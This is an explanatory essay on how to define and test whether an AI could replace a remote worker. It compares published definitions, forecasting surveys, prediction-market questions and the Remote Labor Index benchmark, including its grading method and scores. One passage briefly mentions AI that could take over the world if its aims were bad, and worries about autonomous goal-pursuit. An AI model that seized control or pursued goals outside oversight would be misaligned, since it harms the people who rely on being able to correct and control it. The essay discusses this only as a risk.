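# Measuring Whether AI Could Replace a Remote Worker

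## What a drop-in remote worker is

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that can take over a computer-based job with no more adjustment by the employer than a new human hire would need. The employer gives it an account, a manager and some background reading, and within a few weeks it does what a person in that position would do. AI forecasters use the idea as a threshold. They argue that once such a system exists, firms could automate a large share of office work, and the economy might begin to change as much as it did in the industrial revolution. The threshold is useful only if people can tell whether a system has reached it, and the definition alone doesn't provide a way to test that.

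It helps to have an ordinary job in mind. Suppose a junior analyst works from home for a company that sells office furniture. The analyst has been there eight months, reports to one manager and knows most colleagues only from video calls. A week might go like this:

- Monday: pull last week's orders from the company database and refresh the sales report. Returns in one region have doubled. A message to the warehouse turns up the reason, which is that staff there have started using a new return code. Nothing is wrong with the furniture.
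- Tuesday: the manager asks on a call for "something on whether the discounts are working". The analyst asks which discounts and who will read it, then builds a first comparison.
- Wednesday: the manager wants the comparison split by type of customer. The sales team disputes a figure, because sales and finance count "new customers" differently, and the analyst gets them to agree on one definition.
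- Thursday: present four slides, take questions, and admit to not knowing the answer to one of them.
- Friday: find a mistake in a forecast that went out two weeks ago, correct it, and tell the people who have already relied on it.
- All week: answer messages, and chip away at a new forecasting spreadsheet due next month.

Some of this work would be easy to write down as an assignment with a finished product, but much of it would not, and no job advert would have listed the return code.

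### Aschenbrenner's account

The best-known description of a drop-in remote worker comes from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, imagines an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new human hire, messages colleagues, uses the firm's software and completes big projects alone over the equivalent of weeks. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files and programs. For example, an agent asked about furniture returns queries the database, reads the results and uses them to choose its next step, whereas a plain chatbot just writes a paragraph.

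To work this way, a model needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a working loop. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Aschenbrenner gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring method) of real software engineering tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved about 2% of them, but it solved between 14% and 23% inside the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent. So a claim that a model "can't do" a piece of work means little unless we know what scaffold it had.

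In 2024 Aschenbrenner saw three gaps between GPT-4 and a remote colleague, one of which was context. He compared GPT-4 to a clever recruit who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. He called this the onboarding problem and thought very long inputs might solve it, since a model could then read the documents and message history that a newcomer absorbs in the first month. Those inputs would probably have included the two definitions of "new customer" if anyone had written them down, but they would not have included last Thursday's change to a return code, which only the warehouse knew about.

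Models also had to work on a problem for longer. Aschenbrenner treats each token, the fragment of text a model produces at one step, as a word of inner monologue. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently correspond to a few minutes of human thought. Tens of thousands would correspond to half a workday, hundreds of thousands to a working week, and millions to several months. Beyond a few hundred tokens, GPT-4 went off course or got stuck. He guesses that a fairly small amount of extra training in planning and catching errors might fix this.

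That gap has since narrowed a great deal. In May, the online publication Every (2026) reported that Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert about four hours. This early result came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four hours roughly matches the half-workday row of Aschenbrenner's table, although the time a task takes a person is not the same as the amount of thinking a model does.

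The remaining gap was access to a computer. Aschenbrenner compared the ChatGPT of 2024 to a person isolated in a box who could only be reached by text. A colleague has to join video calls, read shared documents, send email and use the firm's software, even when it is unusual. He thought this gap would be the easiest of the three to close.

"Drop-in" also implies that the worker would be easy to adopt. Weaker models are awkward for a firm to use because staff must redesign workflows and build special software around them, tedious work that Aschenbrenner calls "schlep". A drop-in worker would avoid this because it could rely on the accounts, managers and induction documents the firm already has for its human staff. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that the schlep would take longer than the research still needed to build a drop-in worker. Firms would then still be struggling to fit in the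 weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, and the economic value of AI would jump instead of climbing steadily, which he likened to a sonic boom.

Much of this argument is true by definition, since an AI that needs special arrangements isn't a drop-in worker. But the claim about timing could be false, because firms might rebuild their processes around less capable AI before any AI meets the full standard. Aschenbrenner expected AI by 2027 that could automate basically every job people could do remotely, which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI). He acknowledged that developers might run out of training data, that progress might stop at expert chatbots, and that regulation or social choice could slow adoption in medicine and law. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that the forecast rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner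 also had a financial interest in the subject. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, after OpenAI had fired him that April. Readers who doubt him or his date can still use his description as a standard.

### An older test, and why the new one stops at the screen

The idea of judging AI by the jobs it can do is older than the phrase "drop-in remote worker". In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge in a text conversation can't tell it from a person. Under Nilsson's test, which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs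 they can do acceptably. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special machine for each. Such a system would be much like a recruit who learns the job after being hired.

Nilsson then loosened the test. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he first required programs that can do people's jobs, and later decided that the potential to automate those jobs was enough, whether or not anyone actually did so. He had noticed that a machine might be able to do a job for years while employers, for their own reasons, kept paying people to do it.

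His test, however, covered every kind of job, including those that need hands. Foresight Institute presents it alongside the Wozniak test, a physical task in which a machine has to make coffee in a randomly chosen home. Limiting the test to remote work is convenient because everything the worker receives or produces already passes through a computer. An AI with the analyst's login has, in principle, the same access to the job as the analyst, without needing a robot. Aschenbrenner thought robotics might take longer to work out, as did the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) in their draft research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The limit also makes the comparison fairer, since the manager gets the same kinds of messages, files and calls from a human and from a machine.

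The boundary between remote jobs and other jobs is slightly blurry, since many remote staff visit an office a few times a year and some jobs that people could do from home have never been remote. Still, the drop-in remote worker standard covers fewer jobs than Nilsson's test and sets a harder condition for each, because the AI has to fit into the job as the employer has already arranged it.

### Tasks, jobs and replacement

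Measurement needs to distinguish tasks from jobs. A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, like the analyst's Monday report. A job is a continuing position that combines a bundle of tasks with responsibility for whatever turns up. Nilsson wrote of "the tasks or 'jobs'" that people do for a living, as though the two words meant the same. Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes another line, in which Nilsson says that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people perform for pay.

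Researchers have good lists of tasks, mainly O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks each involves. These lists allow very broad estimates. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of GPT-4's likely effect on more than 18,000 tasks. It estimated that 19% of US jobs would see at least half their tasks significantly affected, and that 80% would see an effect on at least a tenth of their tasks. The study does not estimate how many jobs GPT-4 could hold, since a task can be affected without being automated. It is also harder to place Wednesday's dispute about definitions on a task list than the analyst's report and slides.

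People who discuss AI and work often conflate three claims: that AI can do the tasks, that it can hold the job, and that firms do replace people with it. Each claim requires a different kind of evidence.

The claim about tasks is the easiest to test and has the most evidence behind it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of evaluations by workers to assess AI on over 3,000 labour-market tasks. On GDPval, a test that compares models' work with that of human professionals, the leading models scored about 85% by May 2026, according to Every. AI now clearly does many individual office tasks well.

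Doing well on a test doesn't mean that an AI can "hold down a job", as *Beyond the Turing Test* puts it. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work, including GDPval. They expected rising scores to go with real usefulness, but judged the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a profession from end to end. Ernest Davis, in a 2021 chapter for the OECD, warns that human tests can mislead when applied to AI, because they were designed to tell one human from another. An employer who sees a statistics degree on an analyst's CV can assume the analyst has many abilities that no examiner checked, such as remembering what the manager said two days earlier, but can't assume the same of a machine. Publishing a test's questions makes the scores a still weaker guide to performance in a job,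 which has no fixed set of questions, because developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to test sets fixed in advance, as *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* notes.

Employers decide whether AI replaces a worker, and they may replace someone with AI that can't do the whole job or keep someone whose whole job AI could do. Every found that people in the AI industry, and early adopters outside it, were reporting more work to do than ever, even as the scores rose sharply. These people are an unusual group, but their reports are consistent with firms using AI to do more with the same staff. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe research in which managers are slow to adapt workflows to very capable AI, and in which regulatory approval and human adoption hold back innovation. The furniture company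 might own a system that can do everything on the analyst's list and still keep the analyst, perhaps because the sales director wants a person to answer questions on Thursdays.

A job can also disappear without a machine taking it over. José Hernández-Orallo, in another OECD chapter from 2021, argues from the history of AI that it will first transform work, creating new tasks for people to do alone or share with machines. If the company gives every manager a tool for querying the sales database directly, drops the weekly report, and doesn't replace the analyst when they leave, the position is gone even though no machine ever held it. Employment figures are therefore a poor measure of whether a drop-in remote worker exists, because they could fall before one exists or stay flat long afterward.

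### What counts as transformative

People usually care about the threshold because of transformative AI, a term with several meanings. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

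Karnofsky meant a larger change than readers tend to assume. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Others use "transformative" for smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes three levels, and compares the one it labels simply "transformative AI" to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative while expecting very different amounts of change.

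Because a comparison with the industrial revolution leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with several alternative conditions. One comes close to describing a drop-in worker. It requires AI that can do, unaided and at a cost similar to that of employing people, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or for over half of total world wages. The condition concerns ability and price, so AI could meet it before any firm dismissed anyone. It also covers physical work, so a system that can only work through a computer might not meet it, however good it was at analysis.

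*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) instead defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra labour and capital don't account for, and its growth reflects better methods and technology. If the historical average were 1% a year, the threshold would be 3% to 5%. The 2024 draft also mentions a proposal that would require total output to grow by at least 30% a year, which is about ten times the average of the industrial age and would double the size of an economy in under three years.

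The same draft also lists the drop-in remote worker as a demanding indicator, under which AI would automate all cognitive tasks. It classes this as a technology indicator, separate from those of productivity and growth. The distinction is sensible because a laboratory could build a drop-in remote worker and an employer could try it out, whereas a change in productivity growth shows up in national statistics, possibly years later and mixed with the effects of many other causes.

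The draft also warns that the set of human tasks changes over time, which complicates any threshold based on the share of those tasks AI can do. People have probably already automated more than 80% of the work humans did in 1800, and they found other things to do. Karnofsky avoided this problem by fixing his list of tasks at 2016. A test based on the junior analyst's job would also need a date, since the job will change as soon as the analyst starts automating the Monday report.

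## The choices that turn the phrase into a test

Around the start of 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, pointing out that the model couldn't yet run a vending machine at a profit. That is a real shortcoming, but the charter only requires "most" work and doesn't say how to measure the share of work, so neither could prove the other wrong. OpenAI hasn't settled the matter since. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term.

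"Could replace a remote employee" is just as incomplete. It doesn't specify the unit of work, the share of jobs, the reference worker, the quality bar, reliability, cost, speed, human help, onboarding time, or how far the employer must adjust. These choices matter more as the threshold gets closer. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thinks that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

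### Which work, and how much of it

Besides tasks and jobs, people count work in projects, such as the junior analyst's new forecasting spreadsheet, and in occupations, which include everyone who does similar work elsewhere.

Choosing tasks or occupations as the unit can change a forecast by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. They asked respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when the same would be true of every occupation. For both questions, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases like jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. The combined forecasts gave even odds for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations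 by 2116.

This is odd, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Yet the 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced a gap of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or pictured firms adopting the machines, despite the instructions.

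Answers to questions like these depend heavily on how the question is framed. On the tasks question, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years predicted a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities predicted it within 17. AI has also advanced faster since 2023 than these researchers expected, so their dates are out of date. The gap between the task and job forecasts is still a good reason not to treat one as the other.

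Projects are larger than tasks but smaller than jobs, and they suit bets that need a clear result. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, a question on a play-money prediction market, resolves to the highest official score by the end of 2026 on a benchmark of freelance projects. Any AI system counts if it works within realistic limits and has no unfair advantage over the humans. Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* uses the same leaderboard, where a project counts if a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work. A published score settles both bets, but it covers only projects, so a model could reach 80% without having to do other parts of a job, such as finding out why a warehouse had changed its return codes.

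A test must also specify how many remote jobs the AI has to cover, which could be one, half, 99% or all of them. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* defines remote work as work people can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces 2023 forecasts by Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of that year's fully remote jobs. Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* covers every remote job except those the law reserves for people.

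AI may take a very long time to become able to do the last few percent of paid tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 about all the tasks people are paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of them. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% within 25 years and a 50% chance of reaching 99% within 50, so going from 90% to 99% would take as long as going from 21.5% to 90%. A share also needs a unit, because half of all workers, half of all hours and half of all wages are different amounts of work.

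### Compared with whom, and how well

An AI may outperform a company's newest analyst but not its best one. Miessler (2026), in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, sets the bar at only a system that can replace an average knowledge worker. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper set out five levels instead of choosing one worker for comparison. According to METR, the levels range from matching unskilled people in non-physical tasks to outperforming 100% of skilled ones.

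Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May, contains the most carefully specified recent question. To meet its standard, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. But a footnote to the same post describes the milestone as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which is much harder. For a drop-in worker, the fairest comparison is probably a competent new hire, because neither knows the company yet.

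The quality bar is a separate choice. An AI might have to match the reference worker, beat them, or only do work that someone would accept. Cotra suggests a more concrete bar, based on what would happen to a sector's output if the humans or the AI were removed. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce any output at all. At parity, losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the humans. At supremacy, output would rise if the humans left, as it would in chess if the aim were to win as many games as possible per dollar.

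Farming shows that machines can be very useful without being able to replace people. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machines, but without people they would fall by 100%, so farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Her milestone for AI research is that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, a figure she calls pretty arbitrary. The same thought experiment can be applied to a single job by asking whether the reports would stop, get worse, or improve if the analyst left.

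Reliability concerns how often the work falls below the bar. On Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, the question's creator wanted to base the answer on Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker, and a commenter posted criteria drafted by the model Claude 3.7. The criteria required a 90% success rate on assigned tasks, with no more supervision than an average worker in the same role would need. That threshold is specific, but an analyst who got one report in ten wrong might not keep the job for long, particularly if nobody could tell which reports were wrong.

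### On what terms

Definitions also differ on price. Grace and colleagues require machines to be cheaper than people, while the Forecasting Research Institute allows them to cost up to five times as much. An AI analyst at three times the human salary would fail the first requirement and meet the second. The creator of Manifold's AGI question rules out an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person, but would accept one that is slower but much cheaper, or more expensive but much faster, if it commonly made sense to choose it over a human.

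In November 2026, Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's new model, to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales staff about public works projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business, partly because some of the infrastructure its plan assumed didn't exist yet. He guessed that Fable couldn't yet run it with only 20 minutes of his time a month, but suspected he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week. Since the result may depend on how much human help is allowed, a test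 needs to specify the amount.

Onboarding raises the opposite worry, that a test might be unfair to the machine, since employers don't expect a new analyst to do the job on the first morning. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes a trial lasting several days in which a computer or a skilled professional works through a browser and video calls. A judge designs the work and keeps it secret until the test begins. The subject might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and get feedback along the way. Ng's design gives the computer and the professional the same training, though a few days is much shorter than the analyst's eight months.

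Finally, some tests allow for adjustments by the employer, although "drop-in" suggests that none should be needed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an Anthropic survey that asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding or tools. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the summary *RSP Evaluations* reports that 1 of 18 staff thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and that 4 of 18 gave it a 50% chance with three months of scaffolding work. This sample is very small, and the respondents were judging their own employer's product. METR (2026) concluded that the Opus 4.6 survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

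The vendor can also make the adjustments. In July 2026 Miessler was 85% sure that AI had met his definition. His reason was Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that a firm installs and then treats like a knowledge worker. He had expected the change to need a better model, but he thinks it came from an integration. If he is right, a test of the model alone would have missed it.

### Published definitions side by side

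The test also needs someone to judge the result. Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* resolves to yes if the public knows by 24 December 2027 that some organisation has built something roughly equal to the worker described in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. His verdict is final if he gives one, and otherwise the question's creator decides. One trader lowered their estimate from about 60% to about 50% when asked how much it would matter if the creator alone decided. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the verdict to a majority of its panel.

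In the table, a dash marks a condition that the wording leaves open.

| Definition | Work covered | Human standard | Cost and speed | Human help | Must firms be using it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans | – | "Highly autonomous" | No |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper | None | No |
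| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper | None | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times human cost | – | No, but it must be on sale |
| 99% question, reported by Ord | 99% of current fully remote jobs | – | – | – | No |
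| Manifold, drop-in worker by end of 2027 | Roughly what Aschenbrenner described | – | – | – | No, but it must exist |
| Manifold, all remote jobs by 2027 | Every remote job not legally reserved for people | – | – | None | Yes, at scale |
| Manifold, year of AGI (draft rules) | Almost the whole range of remote workers | From barely literate to rare superstar | Must commonly make sense to choose over a human | – | No |
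| Mollick | Most intellectual tasks done on a computer | As good as most experts | – | – | No |
| Miessler | The job of a knowledge worker | Average | – | – | No |

None of them sets a success rate or an onboarding time. The two Manifold questions based on Aschenbrenner's worker rely solely on his description to cover the employer's adjustment.

Suppose a company sells an AI that beats 95% of professionals at nearly every task in every remote occupation, costs three times as much as a person, and needs an hour of a manager's checking each week. It would satisfy both Mollick's wording and the Forecasting Research Institute's. It would fail both of Grace and colleagues' definitions on price alone, regardless of whether it could do physical work. It would also fail Manifold's question about all remote jobs as long as any of those jobs still involved a human.

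Real verdicts differ in much the same way. Miessler thought AI had probably met his definition in July 2026, yet four months later Mollick judged a newer model only "almost" AGI. Mollick's test is easier in one respect, because he counts tasks and says his wording excludes most actual jobs, which involve more than using a computer. But it is harder in another, because he compares the AI with experts, while Miessler compares it with the average worker. They may also have judged what they saw differently.

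Forecasts can give the same date while predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave 2047, the same year that Grace and colleagues' respondents gave for all tasks. The match means very little because the superforecasters were forecasting AI that could do non-physical work at up to five times human cost, while Grace and colleagues' respondents were forecasting AI that could do every task at less than human cost.

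Manifold's question about all remote jobs also depends on whether firms use the AI. One reader asked how it would resolve if AI could do every such job but some companies couldn't yet afford the switch, or some customers refused it. Under the strict rule the answer would be no, and that result would reflect budgets and customers more than AI's abilities. But someone planning for unemployment might want to know about adoption, and *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists forecasting what could happen instead of what will happen among the common mistakes.

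### The last 1% of remote jobs

Ord doubts that this precision is worth having. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't say at which step they entered it, but they were right to plan for poor visibility and bring ropes. He forecasts a loosely defined kind of AI, one that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

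In his view, a precise substitute such as the 99% question has two faults. It leaves people to work out how the automation of remote jobs relates to what they care about, such as how long they have to make AI safe. It also ties the forecast to the final 1% of jobs. People may keep some of those for humans because someone has to be legally responsible or because clients want a personal relationship, and neither reason has much to do with how powerful AI has become. The 2018 survey, in which the last nine percentage points added 25 years to the forecast, suggests that this second worry is realistic. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that people would keep an advantage in some jobs even after transformative AI had spread through the economy.

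One reply is to exclude such jobs. Grace and colleagues do this with their jury example, and the creator of Manifold's AGI question sets aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for preferring a human. This helps, but it can be hard to tell why someone prefers a human. If the sales director wants a person to present the slides on Thursdays, that may be only a preference, or the director may have noticed that the AI handles awkward questions badly. A simpler remedy is to lower the threshold, as the Forecasting Research Institute does by asking for 90% of tasks. Better still, a researcher could report the share of jobs that AI could do each year, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

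I think Ord is right about 99% only as a choice of number. His argument gives much less reason to leave the reference worker, the price or the amount of help undefined. He grants that vague concepts become less useful near the boundary, and he thinks things are already getting unclear. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil still gave very different medians when they all answered the 99% question, but they were disagreeing about the future of AI. Ball and Cotra could have been disagreeing about what "most" means.

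### Whether a worker is the right picture

Other critics object to using a worker as the model for AI. Developers who picture a colleague may build systems that pursue goals on their own for weeks, when a set of narrower services would be as useful and safer. The picture may also mislead employers, because companies create jobs for people to fill, and those jobs reflect an organisation's habits as much as its needs. The furniture company needs to know whether its discounts work, and until recently the way to find out was to hire an analyst.

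Measuring an ability doesn't oblige anyone to build it, and a test of whether AI could hold the analyst's job is useful even to people who hope nobody will try to build such an AI. But this only partly answers the worry about autonomy, because developers aim at tests, and Ng hopes they will aim at his. A test that allowed a normal amount of supervision, and gave no credit for doing without it, would at least not reward autonomy for its own sake.

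The point about posts is harder to answer, because a drop-in test misses AI that changes work without filling anyone's position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the head of a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents looks forward to humans and AI working as a "co-superintelligence", which a replacement test would not measure. Changes like this need separate measures, and forecasters have tried a few.

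In late 2024, 20 forecasters on the site Metaculus estimated, in answer to *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), that 84% would hand such tasks to AI at least three times a week in 2030. In answer to Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems*, 15 forecasters estimated that AI would do the work of 9.75% from end to end in 2030. The groups are small and the second question covers all workers, not just remote ones, but the estimates fit a future in which delegation is normal and replacement is much rarer. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* instead forecasts US employment directly, with medians of 1% up in 2027, 0.5% down in 2030 and 4% down in 2035. An analyst who hands half the week's work to an AI and keeps the job would count towards the 84% but wouldn't change the other figures.

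## Freelance projects as a test

A company that hires a freelancer makes many of the choices needed to design a test. It writes a brief that defines the scope of the work, agrees on a price, and decides whether to accept the files it receives a few days later. For example, the furniture company might offer $200 for a one-minute animation of a folding desk, then check whether it can use the video. Little of the junior analyst's week consists of work with such a clear scope, price and final product.

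Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, chose freelance projects because each has a clear brief, price and deliverable. This let it check whether an AI can do a freelancer's whole project instead of helping with parts of it. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the resulting benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. Both Manifold bets on freelance projects depend on it.

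### Choosing the projects

The projects come mainly from Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that wouldn't suit a standard test, which left 43. They advertised in each and recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site.

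They supplied 550 projects, and the team threw out more than half, for example because a brief was incomplete or because reviewers couldn't open the files in a web browser. The team also found 33 pieces of work elsewhere online and got their makers' permission to use them. So although people often describe the index as 240 projects from 358 freelancers, some of the 240 came from other people. (The paper's counts by source add up to 247, so a last round of cleaning may have removed seven.)

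Some of the exclusions make the test easier for AI: work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), work that needs a team (such as project management), and open-ended contracts. The researchers also dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have revealed little, but this makes the test harder. Other exclusions were practical, since local photography needs a person on the spot, search-engine optimisation takes months to show results, and most legal work contains private information.

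The final projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The largest include video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio production, architecture and game development. There is also some data analysis, data entry, translation, market research and contract law.

The median project took the human professional 11.5 hours. The mean was 28.9 hours because a few projects took much longer, up to 450 hours. Prices are also skewed, with a median of $200, a mean of about $633 and a maximum of $22,500. Altogether the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991. The professionals reported these figures themselves, often in round numbers, and some prices are estimates of what it would cost to redo the work. The team has completion times for only 84% of the projects.

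### One ring, from brief to verdict

Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the deliverable that the professional produced. In one project, a client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) stone and wants to see the same ring with a marquise-cut stone (pointed at both ends). The input is an image containing a photo of the ring and a table of its specifications. The client wants a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

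The agent receives the brief and the image. At launch, its instructions told it not to ask questions. This makes the project a one-shot task, which has one written brief and one graded delivery, with no questions or revisions in between.

A trained reviewer then reads the brief, opens the professional's ring and the AI's ring side by side, and picks one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would refuse it.
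2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The AI's work meets that standard and is better overall.

The reviewer explains the verdict in writing. Reviewers have about 20 minutes, but at launch they took 11.4 minutes on average, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. If the professional's ring has a small fault, reviewers forgive a similar fault in the AI's. A majority of three reviewers decides the verdict. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that get the second or third verdict. The Center for AI Safety still pays people to review projects because an automated judge it built rated the newest models far too highly.

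When the index launched, an agent given what seems to have been this same project ignored the supplied image. According to Scale AI, it submitted two new pictures of rings that didn't match each other. By July 2026 the results were much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows a ring by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that is clearly better than anything from earlier models. But a closer look shows that its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, are rounded and carelessly made, and a client wouldn't accept it as finished work.

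So the ring added no more to Fable 5's automation rate than an empty folder would have. To measure such partial progress, Mazeika and colleagues also have reviewers compare two AIs' attempts at the same project. They turn the results into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. They set the human professionals' score at 1,000. The best agent at launch scored 509, which implies odds of about 17 to 1 against it in a comparison with the human's work.

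### From 2.5% to 15.8%

That agent was Manus, a general-purpose agent from the company Butterfly Effect. Its automation rate was 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were cheaper than average, with a combined value of $1,720, or 1.2% of the total for all projects.

The successes at launch were mostly in audio, images, report writing and simple data work. Agents could separate a singer's voice from the backing track, make sound effects for a retro video game, or design a Halloween advert. Their failures were often crude. In a review of roughly 400 verdicts, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing or cut-off work in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Many had several of these problems. One agent submitted an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

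The table gives the main scores since then. The numbers of projects come from multiplying each rate by 240. (Mazeika and colleagues say they use a private set of 230 projects for scoring, but the published rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240.)

| System | Setup | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Launch, working through mouse and screen | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | Launch, working through typed commands | 1.7% | 4 |
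| Manus | Its own product | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026, larger budget | 15.8% | 38 |

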